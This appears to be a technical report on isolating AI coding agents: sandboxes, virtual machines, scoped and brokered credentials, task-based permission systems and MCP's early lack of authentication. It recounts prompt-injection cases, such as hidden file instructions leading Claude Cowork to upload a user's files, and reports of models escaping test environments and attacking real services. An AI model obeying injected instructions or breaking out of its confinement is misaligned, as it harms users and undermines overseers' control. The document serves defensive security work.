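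The Sentry adds work to every system call, and gVisor runs only on Linux, so gVisor suits servers better than a group of laptops with different operating systems. Anthropic uses it on its servers for the code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service. Each session gets a temporary file system and has no access to the user's files. This limits the damage a command can do but prevents the agent from working directly on a developer's project.

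**Virtual machines.** A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine and separates it from the host. Anthropic says a dedicated virtual machine provides the strongest separation but is the hardest option to set up.

Claude Cowork runs a virtual machine using the hypervisors that come with macOS and Windows. The virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects and a configuration folder, and the user's credentials stay outside it. Users can mount a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The last option would prevent the most common kind of accident in which an agent deletes the wrong files. But a virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from a company's security software, which is a separate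 problem for large organisations.

Small virtual machines called microVMs have reduced the inconvenience. University of Cambridge guidance for developers uses Docker Sandboxes, which starts a microVM, mounts the project and runs all of Claude Code inside without permission prompts. Sekaran and Selajev, in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, note that each microVM also has a private copy of Docker's engine, so Claude Code can use Docker there. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's built-in sandbox, so developers who need it have to let Docker commands run outside that sandbox with full access.

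Speed is a weak reason to choose the lighter options. Pillar Security gives start-up times of about 90 milliseconds for Daytona, which uses containers, and about 150 milliseconds for E2B, which uses microVMs. An agent may incur this delay only once per session, while a sandbox around each command adds a delay every time. Unsloth measured 50 milliseconds per call with bubblewrap and 110 with Seatbelt. For a task with 1,000 commands, this would add 50 seconds on Linux and nearly two minutes on a Mac.

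The boundaries also differ in how much a confined program can learn about the host. Vaughan (2026) reports that Daytona's containers revealed ten identifying details, including the kernel version and disk serial numbers. gVisor revealed two, and the microVM products E2B and Microsandbox revealed none. Knowing the kernel version can help an attacker choose which flaws to try.

Counts of permitted system calls are harder to interpret. Vaughan gives 57 to 62 for filtered containers and 84 for gVisor. The higher count doesn't show that gVisor is weaker, because its filter applies to the Sentry's own calls to the host, and the confined program would have to compromise the Sentry before it could make those calls directly.

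### Comparisons of sandbox tools

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for Kudelski Security, compared nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell in November. Nono restricts a process on the developer's own kernel, while Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox give the agent a separate kernel. A developer who needs protection against kernel flaws could therefore rule out nono before comparing features, but one who mainly fears a mistaken delete command could reasonably prefer it for its simplicity.

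The German consultancy TNG Technology Consulting tested four ways of confining an agent for its *AI Insight #5*, published in September 2026. It created a project with a fake app and a file full of API keys, then tried six kinds of attack against Claude Code's built-in sandbox, nono, a Docker container and TNG's own safety wrapper, OMAC. None of the four blocked every attack, but all of them did better than an agent with no sandbox. TNG had developed both the container setup and OMAC, so it had little reason to exaggerate their failures.

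## Where does isolation stop protecting the machine?

Most published sandbox failures in coding agents came from something the sandbox didn't cover, such as a settings file that the runtime read too early or a program outside the sandbox that trusted a file from inside it. These failures didn't require breaking the kernel or the hypervisor.

### Settings that took effect too early

Claude Code prompts developers to confirm that they trust a folder the first time they open it. This matters because a project's agent settings can include hooks, which run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access.

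Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic. Three let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code processed a project's settings at startup, before it displayed the trust prompt. A developer who downloaded a repository to review a pull request could have run an attacker's code by opening the folder.

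Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or runs the project's configuration. Anthropic advises other companies to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. It gives the same advice about programs that listen for connections from the same machine, which developers tend to trust because they feel local.

The fix makes security depend more on the trust prompt, and people approve prompts easily. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code merges the lists of permitted folders from the company's, the user's and the project's settings. Once a developer has trusted a repository, its settings can therefore add to the folders that sandboxed commands may write to, so the repository helps define its own sandbox. Trusting a folder is closer to installing a program than to opening a document. Companies can limit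 this a little, for example by having Claude Code accept only the network domains that their administrators have approved.

### Files that other programs trust

A sandbox controls which files a process can write, but not what other programs do with those files. A developer's code editor, editor extensions and Git tools normally run outside the sandbox with the developer's permissions. Many of these tools read project files automatically, including some that determine which commands the tools run. An agent that can write such a file may be able to get a command run outside the sandbox, even though its own processes stay inside.

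Security engineers call the outside program a confused deputy, meaning a program induced to use its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. The kernel can't detect the problem because the trusted program is doing something it has permission to do.

Claude Code reduces this risk by protecting its own settings and the repository's Git hooks. But no vendor can list every file that needs protection, since the list depends on which editors and extensions each developer has installed.

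In July 2026, Pillar Security reported that agents in Cursor, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity could all escape their sandboxes through outside software that trusted them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The vendors disagreed about how serious this was.

Cursor 3.0.0 fixed a flaw that let the desktop program run commands from a project's configuration without the user's approval. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10, or high severity (*CVE-2026-48124*, 2026). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) identifies the commands as Claude hooks (*CVE-2026-48124 Detail*). So it isn't enough for one agent to guard its own configuration if another program also runs commands from that configuration.

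OpenAI fixed a flaw in Codex's list of safe commands, which identified commands by name alone, and paid the researchers a bounty. Techzine also reports a fix for a Docker-related flaw shared by Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. Google accepted two findings about Antigravity as valid but did not patch them. It lowered their severity because it considered them hard to exploit.

Google argues that the attacks require a developer to trust a malicious repository first. Pillar replies that this is the everyday risk coding agents create. Pillar's argument seems stronger, since developers routinely open unfamiliar code and Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands in their prompts.

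But Pillar goes too far when it claims that an agent that can write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". A sandbox with this weakness would still stop a mistaken delete command from reaching the home directory. And a coding agent's job is to write files that other programs will run. The repaired test in the running example will run on colleagues' laptops and probably on the company's servers. The avoidable danger comes from files that run before anyone has decided to run them.

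The agent itself may also trust what it wrote earlier. Claude Code loads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, and other agents keep memories or saved state. Anthropic warns that a prompt injection in any of these will return every time the agent starts. The company expects agents to increasingly need classifiers to check this material at startup.

### Services with more rights than the agent

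A developer's machine also runs background services that do work for other programs. When a sandboxed process sends a request to one of them, the service carries it out with the service's own rights. If those rights are broader than the agent's, the sandbox loses much of its value.

Docker is the usual example, because access to its service amounts to access to the whole machine. If a developer exempts Docker commands from the sandbox, those commands run without its protection. A microVM can instead run a private copy of Docker that has no special rights on the developer's machine.

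Windows has a similar service. Many Windows developers run Claude Code in WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. Linux programs there can normally launch Windows programs, which would run outside the Linux sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox blocks the channel they use to do this, so a developer who needs a Windows program has to exempt that command from the sandbox too.

Vendors sometimes deliberately run a service outside the isolated environment. Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork's local MCP servers inside its virtual machine, then moved them onto the user's computer. In the virtual machine, the servers were harder to audit and tended to break when it updated, and some had to communicate with local programs such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install, and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. This is reasonable,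 but it means Cowork's virtual machine does not protect the computer from a badly written local MCP server.

Claude Code's computer-use feature, which lets Claude open applications and control the screen, also works on the developer's real desktop. Anthropic's documentation describes only one barrier there, a permission prompt for each application.

### The parts a vendor builds itself

Anthropic's engineers say "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". Hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor had faced well-funded attackers for years before anyone used them to confine AI agents. So when Anthropic prepared code execution for claude.ai, it focused its security review on the newer parts its own staff had written around them.

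One of those newer parts, a custom proxy, still caused what Anthropic calls its most consequential incident. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the proxy, which was supposed to restrict where data could go, let files leave Claude Cowork through an approved domain.

Anthropic doesn't give failure rates, and a few incidents at one company can't show how much more often custom parts fail. Age may not be the only reason they do. A hypervisor enforces a fairly simple separation between two systems, while a proxy has to distinguish good traffic from bad when both go to the same place. A mature proxy with the same list of domains might have failed in the same way.

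The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox has a different weakness. It relies on the hostname that a program supplies, so Anthropic warns that the program may be able to reach a host that is not on the allowlist. Anthropic suggests using a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. This closes the gap but adds another home-built component, which can read everything the agent sends. The simpler proxy is probably good enough for a developer working on an open-source library, but a bank might reasonably choose the custom one.

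Where a vendor places each limit also matters. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them work from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still hold if the agent gained full control inside. The other four depend on that kernel, and Anthropic kept them minimal because the outer layers provide the rest of the protection.

Combining isolation layers can weaken one of them. Claude Code's sandbox has a mode for running inside a Docker container that lacks the privileges bubblewrap needs. Anthropic says this mode "considerably weakens security" and recommends it only where something else provides the isolation. A developer who turns it on should rely on the container for isolation.

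### Rules that follow from these failures

The most general rule is to deny access by default and list the files and hosts that are permitted. If the list is missing an entry, a command fails and the developer adds it. This is annoying, but much less harmful than a gap in a list of forbidden files or hosts, which an attacker may exploit without anyone noticing.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real targets. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of each run. A company that lets its agents work unattended could copy both measures.

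The runtime shouldn't load project configuration before the user agrees, the agent shouldn't be able to change it without permission, and reviewers should read it as carefully as code. Developers who only want to look at an unfamiliar repository can open it in a container or virtual machine with no credentials.

The agent should not be able to reach local services unless the task needs them. If the tests in the running example don't use Docker, the agent doesn't need access to it, and an exemption left over from another project only adds risk.

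The last rule is to review what the agent wrote before trusted programs use it. For the pull request, the developer would expect changes to one test and to the project's list of packages, so a new editor setting or build script should stand out. The order matters because an editor may act on a configuration file as soon as it opens the project. One solution is to give the agent a separate copy of the project and merge its changes into the main copy after the review.

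### Why stronger models need stronger boundaries

A sandbox rule is more predictable than a classifier because the kernel blocks a forbidden write every time. But once somebody finds a flaw in the sandbox, exploiting it works just as reliably. The sandbox's strength therefore depends on how hard its flaws are to find, and stronger models make finding them easier.

Developers now have to consider attacks that break out of a virtual machine. These used to require rare skills, and few attackers would have spent that effort on an ordinary laptop. OpenAI now has a "Critical" category for models with such skills. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

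Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. AISI published the tests in December 2026. Escaping a sandbox is a different task, but it also involves finding a weakness that the designers missed.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models also broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI strengthened its security, but its agents escaped again in September. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the earlier upgrades were insufficient.

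OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack its new defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, says that these agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. OpenAI notes that its research settings differ from those of its customers, partly because models in development may not have finished their safety training. A coding agent fixing a test will rarely search for an escape so persistently. Still, developers can no longer assume that a virtual machine will contain every model. Vendors have to keep attacking their virtual machines with the best models available and fix the flaws they find.

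Products for ordinary users have had isolation problems too. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that outside experts had shown how Claude Cowork could break out and access files on a Mac. Anthropic partly mitigated the problem.

But isolation does still work. Anthropic reviewed its deployments in May 2026, before the Cowork report, and found that "the standard primitives held while our own work around them exposed flaws". These primitives were the hypervisors, system-call filters and container runtimes that other software had relied on for years. Most of the known flaws in coding agents have also been in the settings, trusted programs and proxies around the sandbox. Vendors can usually fix such flaws without replacing the sandbox.

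## What do scoped tokens limit that isolation cannot?

Once a sandboxed agent has connected to GitHub, its token determines what it can do there. If the token belongs to a developer with write access to 40 repositories, an agent inside the strongest virtual machine can still change the code in all 40.

A scoped token is a credential that permits only named actions on named resources for a set time. The remote service enforces these limits, so they hold even if the sandbox fails. But a token for one repository cannot stop a mistaken delete command from emptying the home directory, so an agent with a shell also needs isolation.

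### What a token can restrict

Tokens differ in five main ways:

- **Actions.** A token may allow its holder to read code but not change it, or to open a pull request but not delete the repository.
- **Resources.** The same permission can cover one repository or all of them.
- **Intended recipient.** A service should accept only tokens meant for it. GitHub tokens don't work at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and some newer tokens work with only one MCP server.
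- **Lifetime.** Some tokens expire after minutes and some never do.
- **Revocability.** The owner should be able to cancel a token early without breaking anything else. If an agent uses the developer's own login, cancelling it also logs out the developer's other tools. Anthropic gives each Claude Cowork session a separate token, so it can revoke that token and leave the user's login alone.

Many services accept a token from anyone who presents it, so a thief can use an agent's stolen token, but only within the scope granted to the agent.

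### Tokens at GitHub and AWS

GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two kinds of token that developers can create. The older "classic" token covers every repository the developer can access, both personal ones and those of any organisation they belong to. The newer fine-grained token (GitHub, 2022) covers one owner's repositories and can be limited to a single repository. The developer also chooses its separate permissions for code, pull requests, settings and so on. Neither kind can give its holder more rights than the developer has.

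A GitHub App is a program registered with GitHub that has its own permissions and that an organisation can install on chosen repositories. The app can request an installation token, which is valid for one hour. The request can limit the token to particular repositories and permissions; otherwise, the token covers all those the app has. An app can also act for a particular user. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* explains that, in this case, its coding agent gets only the rights that both the user and the app have.

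AWS similarly lets a trusted program temporarily take on a role (a named set of permissions) and receive credentials that expire after a set time. The program can attach a session policy to its request, and the credentials then allow only what both the role and the policy allow. If the role allows reading and changing ten storage folders and the policy allows reading one of them, the agent can use the credentials only to read that one.

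| | Resources | Actions | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub classic token | Every repository the developer can access | Broad groups of permissions | Expiry is optional |
| GitHub fine-grained token | One owner's repositories, or a selection of them, plus read access to all public repositories | Separate permissions, such as read or write access to code | The developer chooses, and "never expires" is an option unless the organisation forbids it |
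| GitHub App installation token | The app's repositories, or a selection of them | The app's permissions, or a selection of them | One hour |
| AWS temporary role credentials | Whatever both the role and any session policy allow | Whatever both the role and any session policy allow | 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, with a default of one hour |

AWS generates temporary security credentials on request and does not store them with the user, according to its *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. AWS also says a role's owner can set the maximum session length to between one and 12 hours.

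The pull request in the running example takes about 20 minutes. A fine-grained token made from one of GitHub's templates lasts 30 days by default, about 2,160 times as long as the task. An installation token lasts one hour, roughly three times as long as the task.

GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens, but they can't be used to contribute to a public project where the developer isn't a member, to work as an outside collaborator, or to access several organisations at once. A volunteer who wants an agent to fix a test in someone else's open-source project may therefore need a classic token, which also gives the agent access to the volunteer's private repositories. That access is risky because strangers can write much of the text in a public project.

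### Counting permissions across 40 repositories

Suppose the developer in the running example can access 40 repositories. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) report in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that an agent using GitHub's MCP server with a broad classic token gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. The agent can use each tool in all 40 repositories, so counting each tool as one action gives 40 × 40 = 1,600 combinations of repository and action.

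The task needs only three actions in one repository: reading the code, pushing to one branch and opening a pull request.

| Credential | Repositories | Actions in each | Combinations | Combinations that can change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad classic token | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 640 |
| Token for one repository, with the same actions | 1 | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| Ideal credential for one branch | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

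Choosing one repository removes 97.5% of the combinations and takes the developer a few clicks. A fine-grained token can remove more by leaving out permissions for things like issues and settings, but it can't be restricted to particular branches. Permission to push counts as one combination in the table, even if the repository has 50 branches and one of them contains the live product. To limit the agent to one branch, the developer needs a rule on the repository or a program that checks each push.

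The number of combinations is only a rough guide to the possible harm. Permission to change a payment system's main branch could easily allow more damage than permission to comment on issues in the other 39 repositories.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's task required only two read tools in one repository. A fine-grained token with read access to only that repository would have prevented the attack, even if the agent had tried to follow the instruction.

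Permissions can also be too broad within one repository. GitHub's ready-made template for updating code and opening a pull request includes permission to change workflow files, which tell GitHub what to run automatically when the code changes. GitHub suggests that developers remove this permission if they don't need it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) uses nearly the same case to argue that permissions should follow from the task, so an agent asked to fix a failing test should not also be able to change the system that builds and releases the software.

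### Keeping the real credential outside the sandbox

Even a narrow token can leak if the agent holds it. Some products therefore use brokered credentials, where a program outside the sandbox keeps the real credential and adds it to approved requests. Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers, does this for GitHub. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) and Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describe the steps:

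1. The developer connects a GitHub account and starts a session. Anthropic copies the repository into a new virtual machine but keeps the real GitHub token outside it.
2. Git, the program that sends code to GitHub, receives a scoped credential for Anthropic's proxy.
3. When the agent pushes its changes, Git sends them to the proxy with this credential.
4. The proxy verifies the credential and checks that the push is going to the session's current working branch.
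5. If both checks succeed, the proxy replaces the scoped credential with the real token and forwards the push to GitHub.

If the new package in the running example is malicious, it won't find the developer's GitHub token anywhere in the virtual machine. It also can't push to the main branch, because the proxy blocks those pushes. Requests to GitHub's API also go through the proxy and can reach only repositories attached to the session.

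This is close to the one-branch credential in the table but somewhat broader, because the branch check applies only to pushes, while pull request operations "work normally". The real token, held behind the proxy, also keeps all its permissions. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warns that a session can access any repository the connected account can see, probably because the developer can attach any of them. Installing Anthropic's GitHub App on only a few repositories doesn't change this. To set a firm limit, a company has to restrict the account itself at GitHub.

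The proxy is also a custom component, and Anthropic's engineers consider such components the weakest layer. A mistake in it could expose far more than one branch. The proxy would be safer if it exchanged the scoped credential for an equally narrow GitHub token instead of adding the developer's full access.

Developers can easily undo the protection by saving their own GitHub token as an environment variable for the session, which puts the token into the virtual machine unchanged. Every command the agent runs can read it, and so can anyone else who uses that environment. For keys to other services, Anthropic now offers brokering on its Pro and Max plans, but not yet on Team and Enterprise.

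Brokering also works on a developer's own machine. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and adds the real key to outgoing requests, while programs inside have only a placeholder. In Docker's cloud version, the proxy selects the key based only on the request's destination, according to Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents*. A malicious program in the sandbox couldn't copy the key, but it could still send requests to that destination with the key attached. The key therefore still needs a narrow scope to limit what those requests can do.

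The model may also leak a credential. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a design in which the agent names a connection and trusted software adds the credential. The model never receives the credential, so it can't repeat it in an answer or a log.

### The files that left through an approved domain

The approved-domain incident in Claude Cowork involved a credential that Anthropic had not issued to the session. Cowork's approved domains included Anthropic's own API because Cowork needs it to run. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a file could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy checked only the destination, so it let the files through.

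The upload used the attacker's access, so a narrower token for the user would not have helped. File isolation limited the loss to the folder the user had shared with Cowork.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding another proxy, which checks requests to Anthropic's API and accepts only those carrying the session's own token. It put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers had no way to distinguish the upload from an ordinary customer saving files to their own account.

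Anthropic now thinks of each entry on the list of allowed domains as a "capability grant", though it used to think of the list as a filter on destinations. Allowing a domain allows every function it offers. In the running example, the agent needs GitHub to push a branch, but GitHub also hosts millions of other people's projects. A package registry accepts new packages as well as providing existing ones, so a developer who allows it should keep any publishing token out of the agent's reach.

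The simplest response is to allow fewer domains. The default list for Claude Code on the web has well over 100 entries, including code hosts, cloud platforms and package registries for many programming languages. This is convenient, but a JavaScript project may need only one or two of them. Developers can replace the default with their own list.

A proxy can also distinguish between requests to the same domain. NVIDIA describes a sandbox whose proxy lets an agent read from GitHub's API but blocks requests that would change anything. This would suit an agent that reviews code. An agent that opens pull requests needs at least one exception, and the proxy then has to check which repository each request concerns. This duplicates much of what a fine-grained token already does at GitHub, although the proxy may still be useful for services with less precise tokens.

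### Permissions written for each task

Creating a new token by hand for every 20-minute task would be tedious, so researchers have tried to generate narrow permissions automatically. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between an agent and its tools. The checker follows a policy, a list of rules about tools and the values the agent may give them. In the running example, a rule could allow the push tool only for the current repository and a branch called `fix-test`. The checker blocks any call that no rule allows, and it decides this without using a language model.

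A language model does write the policy. It starts from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker might control. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that the current policy allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

The new policy must not allow anything the old one blocked. A solver, a program that tests logical conditions, checks this. A change that removes ten permissions but adds one still needs approval, so an attacker who fools the model can't give the agent more access without approval.

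Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of prompt injection attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many of their normal tasks as they did without Progent.

These results barely test the solver's guarantee. Progent approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to represent a careless user, so the low rates came mainly from the policies the model wrote. The first policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every proposed expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so people would see far fewer prompts than Claude Code's early users did. But a reviewer in an experiment is probably more careful than a tired developer.

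*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent depends on correct policies and that hostile text returned by a tool might loosen them. The solver protects against loosening only if someone reads the approval request carefully. It can check whether a changed policy allows more than before, but not whether the original policy was correct.

It is also unclear how well Progent would work for coding agents. AgentDojo's tasks involve banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* points out that nobody has tested such policy checks in software repositories, where documentation often contains real commands. An instruction to run an installation script would look suspicious in a bank statement but is normal in a README.

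A Progent rule can easily restrict a push tool that has separate fields for repository and branch, but for a shell tool it can check only the text of the command, so it has the same weakness as any command list. Progent's easiest installation method also doesn't cover tools built into the agent, which would usually include its shell. Progent therefore seems better suited to an agent's named tools, with a sandbox to confine the shell.

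### Permissions for MCP servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025; first released as "Securing AI Agent Execution") restricts MCP servers instead of individual tasks. Its approach comes from Android, where an app declares the permissions it needs. Each server comes with a manifest that lists general abilities, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders and addresses, and a container blocks everything else.

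For the study, a language model wrote manifests for 296 popular servers. About 83% of the servers needed to make network connections, 80% to read environment variables and 74% to read files. Over half did not need to write files, yet a server running without isolation can normally change any file the user can.

The paper reports that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, but this figure comes from few replies. The researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, and 74% got no response. The paper's percentages imply that 17 developers accepted the manifest and four rejected it. A comparison with manifests that the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers gives better evidence. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 decisions, or 96.4%. Most disagreements were permissions the model had left out, which would make a server fail but not give it too much access.

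In the security tests, the container stopped a malicious server from stealing an SSH key and blocked servers that tried to contact unapproved addresses. It added less than a millisecond to each operation. But it could not stop attacks that used only permitted resources. One malicious server hid an instruction in a tool's description for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server. This broke no rule because the payment server was allowed to make payments.

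### Newer designs

Several papers from 2026 propose even narrower permissions. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) addresses a weakness of OAuth, the standard many websites use to let one program use another on a user's behalf. A bank using OAuth can ask whether an agent may make transfers, but the user may want to approve only one transfer to one person. The paper proposes PAuth, a system in which the user's written task serves as the authorization and services accept only the calls that the task implies.

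PAuth has to infer what the task implies, which can be hard. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a task may be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may lead to broader permissions than the user intended. The phishing email that Anthropic tested on its staff would be a difficult case because the task the employee pasted in included sending the credentials.

Other designs limit how long an agent keeps a permission, or which of several agents has it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) presents PORTICO, a checker for coding agents. With an ordinary sandbox, a file that the agent needs once may stay available for the whole session. PORTICO grants access to one resource for one purpose and ends that access after use. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) divides a coding task among four agents and gives each its own permissions. The agent that runs the tests would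 then have no permission to push code, even though the task as a whole requires that permission.

Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with a small set of permissions and borrow more from a limited budget. While planning, the agent can see how much of the budget each permission would use. That amount rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of three things: untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send something outside. The system multiplies the amount by 1.5 when the session has one of the three and by 3 when it has two, and it refuses any permission that would add the third.

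Applied strictly, this rule would block the running example. The agent reads a stranger's package documentation, works on private code and opens a pull request, so it needs all three. A developer could split the work between sessions, but the rule would still be awkward for ordinary programming. The system is a proposal, and its effectiveness has not yet been tested.

It is hard to say which of these designs is best because, as *Authorization Architectures* notes, the field has no agreed way to evaluate them. A test that measured only security would give a perfect score to a policy that blocked everything. The paper argues that tests should also count wrongly blocked actions, delays and the burden on users.

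### Misuse, convenience and forgotten tokens

No token can prevent misuse of the access it grants. An agent with permission to push one branch and open one pull request can still submit harmful code. The damage stays small only if somebody reviews the pull request before merging it, and if GitHub does not automatically run the new code with more powerful credentials.

Many people also choose broad permissions because narrow ones are inconvenient. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. In another analysis, user and program accounts used only 1% of their cloud permissions. A read-only token fails when the developer asks the agent to fix something, and a token for one repository fails when the work involves a second. After a few such failures, the developer may be tempted to use a classic token, which gives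 broader access.

Even careful developers may struggle to scope tokens narrowly. GitHub lets each user create only 50 fine-grained tokens, which is barely enough for one per repository in the running example and far too few for one per task. Google's documentation covers 517 APIs and often lists several scopes that permit the same operation. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) quotes Google as saying the choice "is left to the developer". Leaving the choice to the agent isn't safe either. In tests that Parkinson and colleagues cite, six of 11 models picked an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

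A narrow token also achieves little if the agent can find a broader one. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. This is true in a fresh virtual machine, but on a developer's laptop, Claude Code's default sandbox can read most of the disk, so the agent may find an old classic token in a settings file. Developers who create a narrow token for an agent should therefore delete the broad ones they no longer need and hide the rest from the sandbox.

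Short lifetimes reduce the harm when a token leaks. If an attacker steals a one-hour token 20 minutes after GitHub issued it, the attacker has 40 minutes to use it. That may be enough for an automated attack, but the token will be worthless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. A task that runs for several hours needs new tokens, so some program has to hold a longer-lived key to request them. For a GitHub App, that is the app's private key. Because this key can produce tokens for every repository where the app is installed, it should never be in the sandbox with the agent.

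## What did the Model Context Protocol ship with in 2024?

In the running example, an MCP server could keep the GitHub token and offer the agent only a tool for opening pull requests. But anyone who can send requests to the server can use that token too, so the server needs to control who can call it. The first version of MCP had no standard way to do this.

Two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, began work on MCP around July 2024. In Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025), they trace the idea to Soria Parra's frustration at copying text between Claude's desktop application and a code editor. A shared protocol also saves work. Connecting 10 AI applications to 100 services separately would take 1,000 connections. With MCP, developers build 10 clients and 100 servers, and any client can use any server.

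Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024 with a specification, software development kits (SDKs, libraries for building clients and servers), and ready-made servers for services such as GitHub, Slack and Postgres. Claude Desktop could use local servers right away, and Anthropic promised tools for deploying remote ones "soon". According to the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol*, developers could use MCP to build "secure, two-way connections between their data sources and AI-powered tools". Anthropic didn't explain there what made the connections secure or mention authentication.

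### The first specification

The project names each version of the specification by date, and the first public version is 2024-11-05 (Model Context Protocol, 2024). In this version, a client starts by sending its own name, version number and supported features to the server. The server replies with the same information about itself, and the client can then list and call the server's tools. This opening exchange doesn't prove that the client is the program it claims to be.

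The specification defined two transports, or ways to carry these messages. With the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a subprocess and talks to it through standard input and output. The other transport, HTTP with Server-Sent Events, lets an independently running server accept many clients over a network. The developers recommended that clients support stdio whenever possible.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) stated that authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification". MCP therefore shipped without a standard mechanism for either, though clients and servers could agree on their own. A company could put a password on its server, but an ordinary MCP client would have no standard way to supply it.

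The specification included security principles, most of them about consent. An application had to get the user's explicit consent before it exposed data to a server or called any tool. The developers warned that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and acknowledged that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Each application had to enforce them itself, often through approval prompts. Many people stop reading such prompts, so this was a weak basis for calling the connections secure.

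### A warning added later

The official Model Context Protocol page on the 2024 transports now has a security warning with three rules for HTTP servers:

- A server must check the Origin header, which tells it which website a browser's request came from.
- A server on a developer's own machine should accept connections only from that machine.
- A server should "implement proper authentication for all connections".

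The specification gives no method for following the last rule. The rule is also only a recommendation, because it uses "should" rather than "must". Developers may set aside a "should" for a good reason, so a server with no authentication could still comply.

An older copy of the same page, Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2024), has no such warning. Neither does the text that the developers deleted in March 2025, when they replaced the HTTP transport in the protocol's draft. They almost certainly added the warning after launch without changing the page's version date, so the first people to build MCP servers probably never saw it.

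This partly explains why early critics were so harsh. In *What MCP Gets Wrong* (spring 2025), the founder of the data company Featureform complained that the first version "does not contain any authentication". Featureform also argued that developers who wanted other companies' AI applications to use their servers would have to expose those servers insecurely.

The first complaint is correct even without the later warning. The second is slightly overstated, because a developer could put a separate login in front of the server. One user in the project's GitHub discussion *Authentication* did this with a proxy that used Google Cloud's access controls, but told others who hoped for passwords or API keys to "forget about it". Featureform was launching a product to fill this gap, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the problem.

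### The local trust model

Suppose the developer in the running example installs a local MCP server for GitHub. Opening the pull request then takes five steps:

1. The developer adds two things to the agent's configuration: the command that starts the server, and a GitHub token.
2. The agent's MCP client starts the server as a subprocess and passes it the token in an environment variable.
3. The model requests the "open a pull request" tool.
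4. The client writes this request to the server's standard input.
5. The server sends the request to GitHub with the token. GitHub checks the token and opens the pull request.

GitHub still authenticates by checking the token in step 5, but there is no authentication between the client and the server in step 4. Adding it would achieve very little, because the server's input normally comes only from the program that started it.

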